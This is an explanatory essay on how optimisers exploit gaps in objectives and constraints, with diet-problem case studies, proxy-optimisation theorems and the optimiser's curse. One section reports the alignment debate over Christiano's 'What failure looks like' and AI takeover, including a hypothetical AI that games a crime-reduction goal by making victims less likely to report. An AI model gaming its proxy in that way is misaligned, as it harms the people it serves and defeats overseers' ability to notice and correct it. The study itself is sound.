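# Why objectives and constraints for optimisation systems are hard to specify

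## What an optimiser is told and what it is not told

Mathematical optimisation means searching a set of possible choices for the one that scores best on a written measure. Companies use it to plan delivery routes, investors to build portfolios, chemists to look for new drugs, and developers to train machine-learning systems. An optimiser is any procedure that does this search, whether the choices are diets, molecules, plans or an AI system's policies (rules for choosing actions).

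An optimiser works only from the written statement of the problem. The people who write it leave out things they care about, often because nobody imagined having to state them. The optimiser may then return an answer that meets every written condition, gets the best possible score, and is useless or harmful. A better search does not help, because the fault is in the statement.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

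Setting up a problem starts with the search space, which is the set of all candidates the optimiser can consider. For a diet, that might be every combination of amounts of the foods on a list. Next comes the objective, the written score that the optimiser maximises or minimises, such as the price of the food. Constraints are written conditions that every acceptable candidate must meet, for instance a minimum amount of calcium. A search procedure then looks for the best-scoring candidate among those that meet the constraints, and that candidate is the result. In symbols:

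$$\text{maximise } f(x) \text{ over } x \in X, \quad \text{subject to } g_i(x) \le b_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k$$

Here $x$ is one candidate, usually a list of numbers, and $X$ is the search space. The function $f$ gives each candidate its score. Each $g_i$ measures something about the candidate, $b_i$ is the limit on that measurement, and $k$ is the number of constraints. A condition such as "at least 90 mg of vitamin C" fits this form once both sides change sign, so that minus the vitamin C must be at most −90. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising minus the cost, and *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook by Boyd and Vandenberghe, writes the general problem as a minimisation.

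Boyd and Vandenberghe describe the method as attractive because the user states what they want and an algorithm chooses $x$. But the algorithm can base that choice only on $X$, $f$, the $g_i$ and the $b_i$. If no constraint covers iron, two diets that meet the constraints at the same price rank equally, even if one contains no iron.

Unlike most optimisation problems, linear programs can be solved by a practical procedure that guarantees the best answer. In a linear program the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. In a diet problem, for example, twice as much milk costs twice as much and supplies twice the calcium. The constraints enclose a region with flat sides, and if a best answer exists, at least one corner of the region is a best answer. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. Computers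 now reliably solve linear programs with many thousands of variables. Linear programs are therefore useful for studying bad answers, because the fault lies in the objective or the constraints rather than in the search.

### A diet of milk and broccoli

Jeremy Kun, who writes a blog on mathematics and programming, introduces linear programming with a shopping problem. By US recommendations, a man aged 19 to 30 needs 3.7 litres of water, 1,000 mg of calcium and 90 mg of vitamin C a day. He can buy three foods and wants to spend as little as possible. Kun's rough figures, with Midwestern prices from March 2014, are these:

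| Food (100 g) | Calcium (mg) | Vitamin C (mg) | Water (g) | Price (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 47 | 89.2 | 91 | 38.1 |
| Whole milk | 276 | 0 | 87 | 10.0 |
| Oranges | 40 | 53.2 | 87 | 27.2 |

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the number of 100 g portions of broccoli, milk and oranges. The linear program is then:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } \; & 38.1x_1 + 10x_2 + 27.2x_3 \\
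\text{subject to } \; & 91x_1 + 87x_2 + 87x_3 \ge 3700 && \text{(water)} \\
& 47x_1 + 276x_2 + 40x_3 \ge 1000 && \text{(calcium)} \\
& 89.2x_1 + 53.2x_3 \ge 90 && \text{(vitamin C)} \\
& x_1, x_2, x_3 \ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

The answer is roughly (1.01, 41.47, 0). The man should have about 100 g of broccoli and 4.2 kg of milk a day, with no oranges, for about 4.53 dollars.

Milk has no vitamin C, so the required 90 mg comes from 101 g of broccoli. That much broccoli also contains 92 g of water, and the milk provides the remaining 3,608 g. We can show that no cheaper combination exists by pricing water at 0.115 cents per gram and vitamin C at 0.31 cents per milligram. At those prices, the nutrients in 100 g of milk are worth 10 cents and those in 100 g of broccoli are worth 38.1 cents, which match the shop prices. The nutrients in 100 g of oranges are worth 26.5 cents, slightly less than the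 shop charges. None of the three foods therefore supplies water and vitamin C for less than these prices, so the required amounts must cost at least 4.53 dollars, which is what the milk and broccoli cost. Mathematicians call this kind of proof a dual solution. Using oranges in place of the broccoli would add about one cent a day.

Still, the result is about 17 cups of milk, which is not a sensible diet. Based on the figures for one cup in University Hospitals' *Nutrition Facts*, that much milk contains no fibre, just over 1 mg of iron and about 77 g of saturated fat. Kun meant this as a toy example to introduce the notation, and his only comment on the answer is about its cost, which is high because there are cheaper ways to get water than milk.

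### Four places where a specification can be wrong

A specification can go wrong in its data, objective, list of constraints or search space, and Kun's small problem goes wrong in all four.

The data given to an optimiser can be wrong. Kun's table gives milk 276 mg of calcium per 100 g, but that is the University Hospitals figure for a whole cup. Nutrition Compare's *Whole milk nutrition facts*, which draws on US Department of Agriculture data, gives 113 mg per 100 g. The error does not change the answer, because 4 kg of milk exceeds the calcium minimum several times over on either figure. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes a delivery company that plans its routes as if every truck had one fixed fuel economy, although consumption varies with speed and the number of traffic lights. Such errors are not always harmless. In portfolio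 selection, Laufer and colleagues report, optimisers systematically put too much money into the assets with the largest estimation errors. This happens because optimisers favour assets with high estimated returns, including those whose returns have been overestimated.

The objective in Kun's problem is price alone, though a man buying food also cares how it tastes. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that advertises the safest possible car. If safety were the only objective, the best car would be one that never moved. An objective that stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out is called a proxy. Laufer and colleagues also cite a risk-scoring algorithm applied to 200 million Americans a year. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of patients' future care as a proxy for their need. Black patients had historically had less access to care, and the algorithm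 systematically recommended fewer of them for extra medical resources. Laufer and colleagues classify this case as mismeasurement. It could equally count as a wrong objective, and the distinction probably doesn't matter much in practice.

The constraints in the diet problem include no minimum for calories, fibre or iron, and no maximum for anything. Similarly, a shirt company that asks for the cheapest cloth supplier can get a factory with dangerous working conditions if it sets no constraint on them. Laufer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the optimisation problem whether such an omission was careless or deliberate.

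Kun's search space leaves out tap water, so all the water has to come from food, which is why the man ends up with so much milk. A transport authority makes the same kind of mistake when it decides how many lanes to reserve for shared cars before setting the toll. Each decision affects the other, so the authority may never consider the best combination of lanes and toll.

A search space can also be too wide. Kun has to state separately that amounts of food cannot be negative. Without that constraint, the program would have no answer, because the man could "sell" 100 g of oranges he does not own for 27.2 cents, replace their nutrients with 60 g of broccoli and 38 g of milk for 26.5 cents, keep the difference, and repeat this without end.

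### Why a person fills the gaps

Suppose the man gives the same three minimums to a friend who is going to the shop. She will not come back with 17 cups of milk, because she eats too and knows that the minimums are only part of what makes food acceptable. She also takes it for granted that water comes from the tap. If the request seems odd, she can ask what it is for. She considers perhaps a dozen meals, all of them things that people already eat, so the absurd combinations never come up. The request works because the two of them share many unstated conditions, none of which a linear program contains until somebody writes them in.

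*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory bankrupts its owner with unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production months earlier. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which carries out requests literally. He expected poor results whenever two agencies foreign to each other work towards a purpose that one has not fully communicated to the other. When people cannot intervene once a machine has started, he warned, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

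Language models can now turn a description in ordinary words into an optimisation problem, but they also fill gaps in the description with guesses. *I blindly assume that supply and demand are equal*, from the documentation of the optimisation software company Gurobi, gives an example. A user wants to redistribute supplies among seven centres, one of which holds 473 units and needs only 36. A language model may add a constraint nobody asked for, that supply must equal demand. If the centres together hold more than they need, no plan can satisfy that constraint.

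### Patches

When an optimiser produces a bad result, people usually add a patch, which is a constraint or penalty meant to exclude that result. A penalty lowers the score of any candidate with an unwanted feature, which discourages the feature without forbidding it.

In Kun's problem the obvious patch is a limit on milk. With his figures and a cap of 1 kg for each food that gets out of hand, successive runs go like this:

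| Patches in force | Cheapest daily diet | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 kg milk, 0.1 kg broccoli | 4.53 |
| Milk capped | 1 kg milk, 3.25 kg oranges | 9.85 |
| Milk and oranges capped | 1 kg milk, 1 kg oranges, 2.15 kg broccoli | 11.93 |
| All three capped | None exists | – |

Each patch prevents the bad result that prompted it, but the next run produces another, more expensive one. This cycle is whack-a-mole patching. The caps don't address the cause, which is that all the water has to come from food. With all three caps in force, the foods can supply at most 2.65 litres of water, so the problem has no solution.

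Adding free tap water to the list of foods does remove the cause. The milk falls to 345 g and the bill to 73 cents. But the surplus milk had hidden two faults that were there from the start. The first diet would have kept the man fed only because it used milk to supply his water. Milk provided nearly all the calories, about 2,500 a day, and the remaining milk provides about 210. The calcium figure was also wrong, which now matters because 345 g of real milk and the broccoli together contain about 440 mg of calcium, less than half the minimum.

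The name comes from an arcade game in which the player hits toy moles as they pop out of holes. The LessWrong post *Whack a mole is not a winnable game* applies it to rules in general. Its author took an engineering course in which students built hovercraft under a list of safety rules. One rule banned lithium-ion batteries because a student's battery had caught fire the year before, and another required grates over the fans because somebody had put a finger in one. The list only grew, and the author argues that this kind of rule-making must eventually fail because it doesn't address the causes of the problems.

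Some commenters disagreed. One pointed out that if there are only a hundred bad strategies, a designer who bans them one at a time will eventually finish. Another compared the work to weeding a garden, which is never finished but still keeps the weeds down. The objection seems right, but much depends on how many bad candidates the search space holds and whether any good ones survive the bans. In the three-food problem, banning all the bad diets eliminates every other diet too. Dantzig tried his own method on a longer list of foods in the early 1950s, when his doctor told him to lose weight, as Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) recounts.

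## Dantzig's diet, one patch at a time

Dantzig's list of foods grew out of a problem that the economist George Stigler published in 1945. Stigler wanted to know how cheaply a person could buy an adequate diet. He had the 1939 prices of 77 foods and nine daily minimums, for calories, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins. He knew of no method for finding the exact answer, so he began by eliminating any food that a mixture of others beat in every respect. He then experimented with the rest and arrived at a diet costing $39.93 a year. It consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, according to *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001).

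Stigler knew how much he had left out. The low-cost diets that professional dieticians published at the time cost two or three times as much as his, which he attributed to their attention to taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone," he wrote of his own results. He was also frank about the limits of his data. Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* that Stigler's article has a passage on what one means by an apple, because the vitamin C in 100 grams ranges from 2.0 to 20.8 units depending on the variety.

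Dantzig learned of Stigler's article from a home economist at the US Department of Agriculture who disliked it. He had asked her for figures on the nutrients in foods because he needed a problem on which to test the simplex method. She was friendly until she understood why he wanted the figures, then quickly listed some references, including Stigler's article, and sent him away. Dantzig blamed her reaction on a footnote in which Stigler remarked that tax-supported bureaucrats, for reasons best known to themselves, recommended low-cost diets at twice the necessary price.

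In the autumn of 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards ran the test on Stigler's data. Nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators divided the 77 foods among them and took about 120 man-days to find the optimal diet, which cost $39.69 a year. The diet Stigler had found by guesswork cost 24 cents more. The optimal diet has beef liver where Stigler's had evaporated milk, and Gass and Harris list the same four other foods for both. It uses only five of the 77 foods, which is typical of a linear program with few constraints.

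This diet cost about 11 cents a day and was the correct answer to the problem as Stigler had posed it. It did no harm because it was only a calculation. A few years later, Dantzig set up a diet problem and planned to follow the diet it produced.

### Four runs at RAND

By the time his doctor put him on a diet, Dantzig had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He decided to use a linear program to choose his meals. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy, because the schedules they produced by solving models were for other people to follow.

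Dantzig changed Stigler's problem in three ways. He used more than 500 foods, for variety, and he limited himself to under 1,500 calories a day. He also replaced the objective, because he wasn't trying to save money. His trouble with diets was that they left him hungry, so he wanted to maximise the feeling of being full. No table of foods lists that feeling. After much thought he settled on a proxy, which was the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. In symbols, his problem was roughly this:

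$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \; & \sum_j (w_j - h_j)\,x_j \\
\text{subject to } \; & \sum_j c_j x_j \le 1500 && \text{(calories)} \\
& \sum_j a_{ij} x_j \ge b_i && \text{(minimum of each nutrient } i\text{)} \\
& x_j \ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_j$ is the amount of food $j$. One unit weighs $w_j$, of which $h_j$ is water, and supplies $c_j$ calories and $a_{ij}$ of nutrient $i$. A food does well if it is dry and has few calories. The calorie limit is the only upper limit that Dantzig mentions, so the diet could include almost any amount of a dry food with almost no calories.

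Dantzig told his wife Anne to cook whatever diet RAND's IBM 701 computer produced, starting that evening. When he read her the list of foods, she found it a bit weird but conceivable, and he then added that it also included 500 gallons of vinegar.

The fault was in Dantzig's source data, which listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so every kilogram counted as a kilogram of solid food. Five hundred gallons, or about 1,900 litres, therefore added nearly two tonnes to the objective's measure of fullness. Dantzig patched this by deciding that vinegar wasn't a food and taking it off the list. Correcting the water content would also have worked, and it would have suggested checking other foods for the same error. He doesn't say whether he did.

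The next day's diet again looked plausible, except for 200 bouillon cubes. This time the problem was a missing constraint. Bouillon cubes are dry, low in calories and full of salt, and Dantzig had set no limit on salt. To find out how many he could manage for breakfast, he dissolved four in a cup of hot water, but it was so salty that he had to spit it out.

Dantzig called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt, since too much was surely dangerous. The doctor replied that they didn't need one, because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The requirements were therefore adequate for their intended readers, but Dantzig had copied them into a linear program that contained no substitute for the readers' good sense.

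Dantzig limited bouillon cubes to three a day, which he claims is how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began. The bound left every other salty food on the list unlimited, whereas a maximum for salt itself would have covered them all, but the next run's diet did not rely on another salty food.

The next diet included two pounds of bran a day. The problem again lacked an upper limit, which nobody had thought to write because nobody eats bran by the pound. Anne doubted that Dantzig would even make it to the hospital if he ate that much. She offered to buy finely milled bran and allow him a couple of cupfuls a day, and Dantzig added a matching upper bound.

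The next menu was almost identical, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses (the dark syrup left over from sugar refining) instead of the bran. Dantzig had limited only the bran, so the best diet still available used another food that he supposed had much the same nutrients.

Dantzig didn't add a patch for the molasses, because Anne had had enough. She told him she had been studying the computer's menus and could use some of their good ideas, and she put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

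Over the four runs, Dantzig removed vinegar and limited bouillon and bran, but he kept his original objective of maximising dry weight within 1,500 calories. He never reports asking how much dry weight it takes to feel full, or whether two pounds of bran would feel like a meal.

### How far to trust the story

Dantzig published this account in a light-hearted essay some forty years after the events, and no independent record of the runs seems to have been found. *Optimized Diet*, a section of a linear programming textbook by Matoušek and Gärtner, retells the story with the comment that its truth is "not entirely out of the question". In their version, the vinegar comes to several litres a day.

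The smaller figure is easier to believe. For 500 gallons to fit within 1,500 calories, the data would have to list vinegar at no more than three calories a gallon, far too low for real vinegar. Either the calorie entry was wrong as well as the water content, or people exaggerated the quantity when retelling the story.

Anyone can reproduce the kind of failure Dantzig describes. Matoušek and Gärtner do so with an invented restaurant that must add vitamins and fibre to its dishes as cheaply as possible, using carrots, cabbage and pickled cucumbers from the cellar. The optimal side dish costs seven euro cents and consists of 9.5 g of carrot, 38 g of cabbage and 290 g of pickled cucumber. They expect it would fail the next inspection and the owner would have to set a maximum for cucumber. They also observe that few people can say exactly what they expect from their diet, and that it seems much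 easier to write such requirements for somebody else. Fulkerson had made a similar point when he told Dantzig that their models were for other people.

### What later diet modellers added

Diet modellers after Stigler mostly worked on the constraints. With 16 nutrients instead of nine, the cheapest diet at July 1975 prices had seven foods, but it still included well over a pound of flour a day and a small piece of beef kidney. Other modellers added constraints specifically for palatability. They required a minimum number of meals between servings of the same food, set lower and upper limits on categories of food, and made foods that people eat together, such as bread and butter, appear together. They also allowed only whole servings.

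*Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* (Garille and Gass, 2001) returned to the 77 foods with newer prices, nutrient data and recommended allowances. It also traced how the problem had influenced dietitians and nutritionists looking for cheap, wholesome diets. The optimal diet for a man aged 25 to 50 cost $1.78 a day and contained 12 foods, according to *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), a press release from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. This diet is closer to ordinary eating than Stigler's, with oats, milk, peanut butter, bananas and a little orange, but it also includes more than seven tablespoons of lard and about a third of a gram of beef liver.

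Some of its faults are not visible from the menu. Both the men's and women's diets exceeded the upper limit for manganese and had too little copper and polyunsaturated fat. The men's diet also had too little carbohydrate. Presumably none of these limits was among the constraints, since an optimal solution has to meet every constraint.

INFORMS says that the diet problem doesn't produce diets for people to follow literally, but that it is very useful for mixing chicken and cattle feed. One likely reason is that a list of nutrients and prices covers most of what a farmer wants from feed, but much less of what people want from their own meals.

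Upper limits on nutrients help a good deal. Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, note that early diet models often had only minimums for a few nutrients, and that their solutions therefore contained few foods in extreme quantities. They show how further constraints change the result with an example for a 30-year-old woman. She can buy black beans at 36 cents a serving and butternut squash at 51 cents. If $x$ and $y$ are her daily servings of each, her limits on iron (in milligrams) and vitamin A (in micrograms) are:

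$$18 \le 2.71x + 0.98y \le 45, \qquad 700 \le 745y \le 3000$$

The cheapest diet within these limits is 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash, for $2.75 a day. It supplies only 878 of the 2,330 calories she needs.

The obvious patch, requiring 2,330 calories, rules out every diet of beans and squash. Even if she eats as much squash as the vitamin A limit allows, she needs about 16 servings of beans to make up the calories, which puts her iron over the limit at roughly 47 mg. If she can also buy corn flour at 33 cents a serving, the cheapest diet that meets every limit is 4.82 servings of corn flour, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash. It costs $2.48, less than the inadequate diet she started with.

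Wallingford and Masters built the full version as a classroom exercise, using foods on sale in Boston. It has 21 lower bounds and 16 upper bounds on 22 nutrients, plus a requirement that the calories balance. Its solution consists of familiar foods that students can imagine eating, though it would still fall short of official dietary guidelines.

Kun had less success in 2017, when he wrote a diet program for his father, who wanted to eat as few calories as possible while getting the recommended amount of each nutrient. An early version required a certain amount of water, and its solution met the requirement with two litres of red wine a day. Kun had no figures for the alcohol in each food, so he couldn't limit alcohol directly and capped every food at one kilogram instead.

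The published solution hit the cap with exactly one kilogram of raw alfalfa sprouts. It also included 88 g of fresh rosemary, 39 g of curry powder and about 300 g of muscat wine. Kun got this result despite constraining 29 quantities, many of them with both upper and lower limits. His 800 or so foods were an arbitrary selection from a government database, while Wallingford and Masters used what a student could find in local shops. That may explain much of the difference, although the objectives differed too. Kun's father tried putting all the ingredients into an omelette or a smoothie, but the results were so unpalatable that by January 2018 he appeared to have given up.

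### Whether people will always notice

People who disagree about the future of AI draw different lessons from Dantzig's diet. The dispute began with *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. If he wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, he can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. But he can't use trial and error to find out whether a vote for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. He expects people to build proxies for what they care about, and he expects the proxies to diverge from it over time.

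*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers Dantzig as a historical counterexample. In its account, the simplex method and the first computers suddenly made a wide class of problems solvable in the 1940s. Somebody at the time might have worried that society would forget about love, honour and justice because nobody could calculate them. Instead, people applied the new tools as widely as they could, soon noticed where the answers were bad, and stopped using them there. When the method's answers for Dantzig's diet included vinegar and bouillon cubes, he went back to a common-sense diet. The post argues that such experimentation rarely causes large-scale harm, so anyone who expects AI to be different should explain why, though it doesn't claim that this objection is decisive.

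The post simplifies the ending a little, since Anne took some of her ideas from the computer's menus, but its main point is right. The Dantzigs spotted each absurd item before it could do any harm worse than a mouthful of brine.

Christiano agrees that this kind of repair will work for a while, as people recognise the problems, improve the proxies and impose ad hoc restrictions. He expects it to stop working when the systems become too complex for people to follow. The repairs would then depend on automated trial and error too, which would also optimise for something measurable. He doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes the most likely risk as a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

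Both sides accept that people can fix the failures they see, but they disagree about how long people will keep seeing them. One reader of the LessWrong post replied that Dantzig's experiments carried almost no risk because his computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore. A system that acts on its own could do unexpected things before anyone realised.

A commenter on Christiano's essay was more optimistic. Suppose people tell an AI system to reduce crime, and it lengthens the crime report form so that fewer victims fill it in. People would quickly notice this and forbid it. The commenter thought developers would have to patch such a system many times before it found a method that nobody noticed. By then, many similar failures elsewhere would have taught people what to look for. But the example also implies that patching leaves in place the failures people don't notice.

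The diet cases include both obvious and hidden errors. Anyone can reject 500 gallons of vinegar without training in nutrition, but rejecting two pounds of bran took some judgement about how much a body can tolerate. Nobody eating the updated Stigler diets would have noticed the copper shortage. It was found by checking the finished diet against a minimum for copper that nutritionists had already set.

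## Why whatever is left out gets pushed to an extreme

The excesses in Dantzig's menus were always large, such as 200 bouillon cubes or two pounds of bran. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, quoted in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". At least three mechanisms produce such results. Linear programs use few ingredients, so they need a lot of each. All optimisers take resources away from goods that the objective leaves out. A search for the best-looking option also tends to find options whose scores are wrong.

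### Corner solutions

Suppose a linear program has $m$ constraints, not counting the rule that amounts cannot be negative. If it has an optimal solution, it has one in which at most $m$ of the amounts are above zero. Stigler's problem had 77 foods and nine minimums, so at least one of the cheapest diets must contain nine foods or fewer, whatever the prices. The diet Laderman's clerks found had five foods.

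With $n$ foods, each diet is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions. Each of the $m$ constraints puts one flat boundary on the region of acceptable diets, and each food adds another, where its amount is zero. A corner is a point where at least $n$ of these boundaries meet, just as two walls and a floor meet in the corner of a room. At most $m$ of them come from the constraints, so at least $n - m$ must set a food's amount to zero. In Stigler's problem, every corner therefore leaves out at least 68 of the 77 foods. One of the best diets always lies at a corner, so it contains at most $m$ foods.

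Kun's three-food example shows the same thing. Suppose the man buys some of each food and gets exactly the water and vitamin C he needs. Swapping 100 g of oranges for broccoli and milk, as described earlier, saves him 0.7 cents. Because the objective is linear, every further 100 g he swaps saves the same amount, so he has no reason to stop until the oranges are gone. A real shopper would eventually get tired of broccoli, but the objective doesn't include diminishing returns.

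If individual foods are capped, all but at most $m$ of them are still at an extreme, either zero or exactly the cap. This is why the diet for Kun's father had exactly one kilogram of alfalfa sprouts. Adding a constraint on a nutrient can instead bring another food into the diet, which is probably partly why diets grew longer as modellers added nutrients.

All of this can happen even when the objective is correct. If price were all that mattered, a diet of five foods would be the right answer. The theorem doesn't apply to curved objectives, whose best answer can lie well away from any corner, but they have a different problem.

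### Goods that the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an optimiser that has a proxy as its objective. They describe the world by the amounts $s_1, \dots, s_L$ of $L$ goods, and they assume:

- True value $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every good.
- The goods compete for resources. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ is continuous and also rises with every good.
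- Each good has a minimum, $b_i$.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every good it counts, but it counts fewer than $L$ of them.
- The optimiser changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy as far as it will go.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every good the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. To prove this, they consider what would happen if an omitted good were above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would free resources and leave the proxy unchanged. Spending those resources on a good that the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the proxy cannot have been at its highest.

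Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because those are easier to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens if the proxy contains any other two of the four.

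A smaller example shows the turning point more clearly. Two goods, in amounts $a$ and $b$, share a budget of 100. True value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only $a$. The world starts with 10 of each, which leaves 80 of the budget unused. The last column uses $\ln a + \ln b$ as the true value instead.

| $a$ (the proxy) | $b$ | $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ | $\ln a + \ln b$ |
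|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | no lower limit |

Until $a$ reaches 90, the optimiser draws on the unused budget, and the proxy and true value rise together. Anyone who checked during this stage would conclude that the proxy worked. After that, every further unit of $a$ comes out of $b$, and the proxy gains another 11 per cent while true value falls by 21 per cent. With logarithms the loss has no limit, because each halving of $b$ subtracts 0.69 and $b$ can be halved indefinitely. The best split in either version is 50 of each, but a split with more $a$ always scores higher on the proxy.

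The table assumes that the optimiser uses up the spare budget before it reduces $b$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call such an optimiser efficient, but their first theorem holds without this assumption. An optimiser that started by reducing $b$ would reach the same final state, but without the early improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value down to any given level, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of value $u$, the set of states that the cost limit allows and that are worth at least $u$ is compact. In this model, that means nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without either running out of resources or falling below $u$. The condition typically holds when goods have diminishing returns, or when they become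 more costly to increase.

### Objections to the key condition

Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

It is too weak because of the proviso about how far the omitted good can fall. Neth's example has two goods, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can go below zero. True value is $x + y$, the limit on resources is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy counts only $x$. Compactness holds. If the optimiser starts with 2 of each good, it ends with about 4.25 of $x$ and no $y$, so true value rises from 4 to about 4.25. If it started with 3 of each, true value would fall from 6 to about 4.25. The theorem covers cases where $y$ can fall much further than it can here.

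The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower bound. Neth passes $x + y$ through an S-shaped function that keeps true value between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the optimiser reduces $y$ as before and doesn't reach the best state, where $x$ and $y$ are both about 3.32. So a proxy can fail even when true value has a lower bound.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted good. The first theorem then implies that the optimiser cannot end in a best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted good starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The optimiser must then end in a worse state than the one it started in.

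The square-root example satisfies Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance. Its value ends at 10, below the maximum of 14.1 but well above the starting value of 6.3. If the world had started with 30 of each good, for a value of 11, Actual Balance would have held and the optimiser would have done harm. The logarithmic version satisfies Actual Balance from any starting point.

These conditions fit the problem better than compactness does, though Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to prove. The theorem already puts the omitted good at its minimum, and whether this is worse than the status quo depends on the case. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The argument applies if no quantity of worthless papers could make up for the loss of the good ones, which seems right for a department. It seems less clear that a similar condition holds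 for a farmer who mixes cattle feed and ignores its colour.

Both conditions also concern only the end of the process. Nothing in the model determines how long the good stage lasts, so the model gives no reason to reject a proxy that people use briefly and then drop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do well by repeatedly changing the proxy. At each step, it has to include the goods that matter most at that moment, relative to their cost. If the optimiser is efficient and moves slowly enough between updates, true value rises each time. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every good and how much each one matters, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests, more modestly, that people optimise until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This works only if somebody notices the decline, and Neth concedes that the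 effects may be delayed.

### Errors that make an option look good

Portfolio optimisers tend to pick overestimated assets, and any search among uncertain estimates has the same tendency. Suppose ten options are equally good, and the estimate of each one's value has a random, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54 too high, so whoever picks that option expects it to be better than the others when it isn't. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out their results.

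| Number of options | Average overrating of the one chosen (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The figures for 100 and 1,000 options come from the general formula for the average of the highest of $n$ estimates. If $f$ is the density of each estimate and $F(v)$ is the chance that an estimate falls at or below $v$, that average is

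$$\int v \, n F(v)^{n-1} f(v) \, dv$$

The curse does not depend on normal errors or on equal options. Let $V$ stand for estimates and $\mu$ for true values. Call the option with the highest estimate $i$, and the option that is truly best $j$. Then

$$V_i - \mu_i \;\ge\; V_i - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

The first step holds because $j$ is truly at least as good as $i$, and the second because $i$ has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, which is the amount by which the chosen option is overrated, averages zero or more.

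The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they originally reported an average overrating of 0.22. They raised this to 0.54 in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007), after a reader pointed out a mistake in their simulation.

When all the errors are of similar size, picking the highest estimate is still sensible, and only the expectation of how good that option will be is wrong. The choice itself gets worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. If 20 options have equal value but the errors for ten of them are ten times as large as for the rest, the highest estimate will belong to one of the unreliable ten more than 99 times in 100. The optimiser will keep choosing the unreliable options even if they are slightly worse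 than the others.

Errors in data have the same effect. If five entries in a table of 500 foods contain gross errors that improve the food's score, a person who picks a food at random has a one per cent chance of choosing a bad entry. An optimiser will probably pick one, because the errors have put those five foods at the top. A single wrong figure for the water in vinegar could therefore decide Dantzig's first menu. The menu could then include an extreme amount of vinegar, because in a linear model a food that scores best per kilogram scores best for any number of kilograms.

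A spot check of the data is therefore poor protection. Someone who checks 25 of the 500 entries at random will miss all five errors about three times in four. Checking the entries behind the optimiser's answer is far more likely to find them. Errors that all the options share matter less, as Smith and Winkler point out. If every price in the table is ten per cent too high, the cheapest diet stays the same.

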